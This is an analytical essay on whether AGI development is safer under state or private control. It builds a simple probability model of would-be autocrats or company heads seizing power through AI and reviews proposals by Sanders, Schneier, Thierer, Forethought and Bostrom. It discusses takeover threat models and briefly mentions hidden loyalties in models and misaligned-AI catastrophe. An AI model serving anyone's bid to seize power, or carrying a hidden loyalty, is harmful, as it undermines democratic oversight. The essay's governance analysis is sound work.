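A president who wanted to confiscate AI companies would have to get around several legal limits. The Defense Production Act doesn't let the government take ownership of companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's approval, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A president who could get around these limits could also confiscate a newspaper.

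Others want a milder option, partial public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, objects that a handful of billionaires are shaping the future with almost no democratic input. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also defend public stakes, though they criticise the Trump administration for taking them in more than two dozen companies with little public debate. They point out that European governments own parts of Volkswagen and Renault. Germany and France are still democracies, so public shareholding doesn't ruin a democracy by itself. But neither company makes anything that could help a leader monitor voters or prosecute opponents.

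The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) propose, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, waiting for the two companies to fail and then turning them into national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional public bodies could own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities. Spreading ownership this way would make capture harder, since a president would have to win over many owners. But the laboratories would be federal agencies, and after *Slaughter* a president might well be able to dismiss their leaders.

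### The case against

Adam Thierer's June 2026 essay for R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalization and partial government stakes. He argues largely that innovation would suffer because officials would choose which companies and ideas to support, and the United States would lose the competition that made its technology industry strong. He may be right, but a state project that innovates slowly could still be safe for democracy. His arguments about political interference and free speech are more relevant to this section.

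Thierer cites OECD reports which found that politicians meddle in state-owned companies and sometimes use them for patronage or political finance. In a recent American example he gives, the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Saving a steel plant is fairly harmless and probably popular, but the same kind of influence over an AI company could affect its models' answers about the president.

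Thierer's other example supports his case less well. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked how they covered the Iran war and what a talk-show host said about Trump. Carr could make these threats even though the broadcasters are private companies. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which should be harder to aim at one company than a licence is, but Turkey's government used ordinary tax law to target the Doğan group.

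Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging all the leading projects would end the competition that makes companies sell their best systems widely. A merger would also remove the people best able to expose wrongdoing, such as rival experts who might find a hidden loyalty in a model. It would also bring the project closer to the White House, because a president can supervise one project more closely than several.

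A government could try to undo these effects with rules, for example by requiring the project to share its models. But whoever controlled the project might be able to change or ignore the rules. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also expects the difference between a good and a bad version of either to matter more than the choice between the two arrangements.

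This is an argument against having one project, so it doesn't rule out every kind of state control. A government could fund several competing laboratories, and a private company could end up with the only project by buying all its rivals.

Some socialists oppose nationalization too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a change of owner wouldn't alter this.

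### A simple model

Both sides are worried about someone using AGI to take or keep power unlawfully. They disagree about who is more likely to do it. Three numbers are enough for a rough comparison:

- *p* is the chance that a would-be autocrat takes office.
- *c* is the chance that this leader then gains the AI and uses it to stay in power.
- *a* is the chance that someone else seizes power through the AI if no such leader takes office. This could be a chief executive, a general or the head of the project.

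The total risk over a given period, here 20 years, is:

Risk = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose *c* is 0.6 under state control and 0.3 under private control, because a president would command a state project from the start but would first have to take control of private companies. Suppose *a* is 0.02 under state control and 0.06 under private control, because a chief executive faces fewer checks than an official.

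If *p* is 2 percent, the would-be autocrat adds 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2 percent, to the risk under state control. Everyone else adds 0.98 × 0.02, or about 2 percent, for a total of 3.2 percent. The same calculation for private control gives 0.6 percent plus 5.9 percent, or 6.5 percent.

| Chance of a would-be autocrat (*p*) | Risk under state control | Risk under private control |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
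| 10% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 12% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| 18% | 12.4% | 10.3% |

So state control is about half as risky in a very stable democracy, and somewhat riskier in a shaky one. The reason is that state control adds 30 percentage points to the risk if a would-be autocrat takes office, and removes 4 points if nobody like that does. The two effects balance when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.04 / 0.30

which gives a *p* of about 12 percent. This tipping point moves a long way when the guesses change.

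| Change to the starting values | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Safeguards lower *c* under state control from 0.6 to 0.4 | 29% |
| Companies resist less, so *c* under private control is 0.5 | 29% |
| Company heads are less dangerous, so *a* under private control is 0.03 | 3% |
| Company heads are more dangerous, so *a* under private control is 0.15 | 30% |

Two people who agree about the health of American democracy could still disagree about nationalization, just because one trusts the chief executives of AI companies more. Good safeguards on a state project can also matter as much as the health of the democracy.

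### What if AGI makes the presidency a bigger prize?

So far *p* has been the same under both arrangements, but state control might raise it. If the presidency came with command of AGI, people who want power would have more reason to run, and their backers more reason to fund them.

Suppose *p* is 10 percent under private control. If *p* were the same under state control, state control would be slightly safer, with a risk of 7.8 percent against 8.4. If state control raised *p* to 15 percent, its risk would be 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 10.7 percent, and private control would be safer. A rise to just over 11 percent would be enough to reverse the ranking. In a very stable democracy, where *p* starts at 2 percent, state control would have to raise it to nearly 8 percent to become the riskier option.

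Nobody has measured whether control of AI would attract worse people to public office. The closest evidence may be a 2013 study of Brazil by the economist Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, which compared towns just above and below the population thresholds that determine how much federal money a town gets. More money led to more corruption and weaker candidates for mayor. This supports the idea that a more valuable office attracts worse people, but AGI would be very different from a town budget, and the study measured corruption rather than autocracy.

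Private control could also raise *p*. The owner of an AI company could spend heavily on a candidate who promised to leave the company alone, or use its models to help that candidate win. If private control raised *p* from 10 to 15 percent and state control did not, the risks would be 9.6 percent for private control and 7.8 percent for state control. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them?

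The most evidence is available for *p*. The values of 2 and 18 percent are 20-year risks of democratic breakdown, so they are probably too low for *p*, which also covers cases where would-be autocrats fail to end democracy. The average rate of backsliding since 1992 would put *p* at 42 percent, though the figure for rich countries is lower.

With *p* at 42 percent, the model gives a risk of 26 percent under state control and 16 percent under private control. But *p* and *c* have to describe the same group of leaders. A *p* of 42 percent counts many leaders who would fail or give up, so *c* should be lower. Halving both values of *c* lowers the risks to about 14 and 10 percent, and private control is still safer.

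The evidence supports the direction of the difference in *c* but not its size. Leaders in Hungary and Turkey usually took over state bodies faster than private companies, and Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in court. None of these cases involved AGI, so 0.6 and 0.3 are guesses. The gap would be much smaller in a country whose courts no longer protected owners.

Almost no evidence supports the values of *a*. No company head has overthrown the government of a modern rich democracy. Keeping a job against the board's wishes, as OpenAI's chief executive did in 2023, is very different from seizing a country. Officials also pose a risk, since generals have led far more coups than businessmen have.

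A better precedent might be the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army that came to rule much of India in the century after 1757. It shows that a company can become a government, and that its home state can step in. Parliament gradually brought the company under control, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. Forethought likewise thinks a private company is less likely than a state project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has more force and can watch it or take it over. That is a reason to choose a low value for *a*. But a would-be autocrat could use the same force against the company, which is a reason to choose a higher *c*.

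### What the model leaves out

Developers could accidentally lose control of an AGI without anyone trying to seize power. Competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single project would reduce that pressure. But Forethought points out that a merged American project might prompt China to speed up, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer or to find faults in each other's systems. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and accepts that a higher figure could change its conclusion about a merger.

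Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of foreign states stealing AGI is almost enough on its own to justify a state project. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide or require strong security at several companies.

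The risk of accidents or theft could determine which form of control is better. When *p* is 18 percent, private control is safer by only 2.1 percentage points. State control would be the better choice overall if it lowered the combined risk of accidents and theft by more than that, assuming all these disasters are equally bad.

Many proposals combine state and private control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies should build AGI under government regulation and sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and pension funds. Anything dangerous would then need the agreement of both the company and the government. He also wants legal and technical barriers to nationalization, and expects rich and powerful shareholders to defend the company. That expectation seems optimistic, because in Hungary and Turkey businessmen close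 to the government profited from takeovers.

If the double veto worked, *c* might stay at 0.3 while *a* fell to 0.03. With *p* at 10 percent, the risk would be 5.7 percent, lower than under either pure form. But a mixture can combine the faults of both. If officials inside the company gave the president influence over it, and the company's size still protected its chief executive, *c* might be 0.5 and *a* 0.05. The risk would then be 9.5 percent, higher than under either pure form.

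Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that combines several governments with private contractors. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as changes to the AI's basic rules, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. The model files would be split among those countries, and each would have a switch to shut down the data centres. The proposal relies on the argument that most democratic leaders don't want to be autocrats, so would-be autocrats are less likely to lead most members of a coalition than to lead one particular country. Forethought tentatively prefers this to both a purely American project and regulated private companies, but worries that it would be slow and would concentrate power more than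 the companies do.

In the model, the choice is permanent, but private control is easier to reverse than state control. A government that leaves AGI with private companies can usually take them over later if their owners become dangerous, while a president who has AGI and wants to stay in office has no reason to give it up. That favours waiting, especially when *p* and *a* are uncertain. The main objection is that a government could wait too long. Forethought expects a government to step in anyway once a company gets close to enormous power, and warns that a project set up in such a hurry would probably leave out allied countries.
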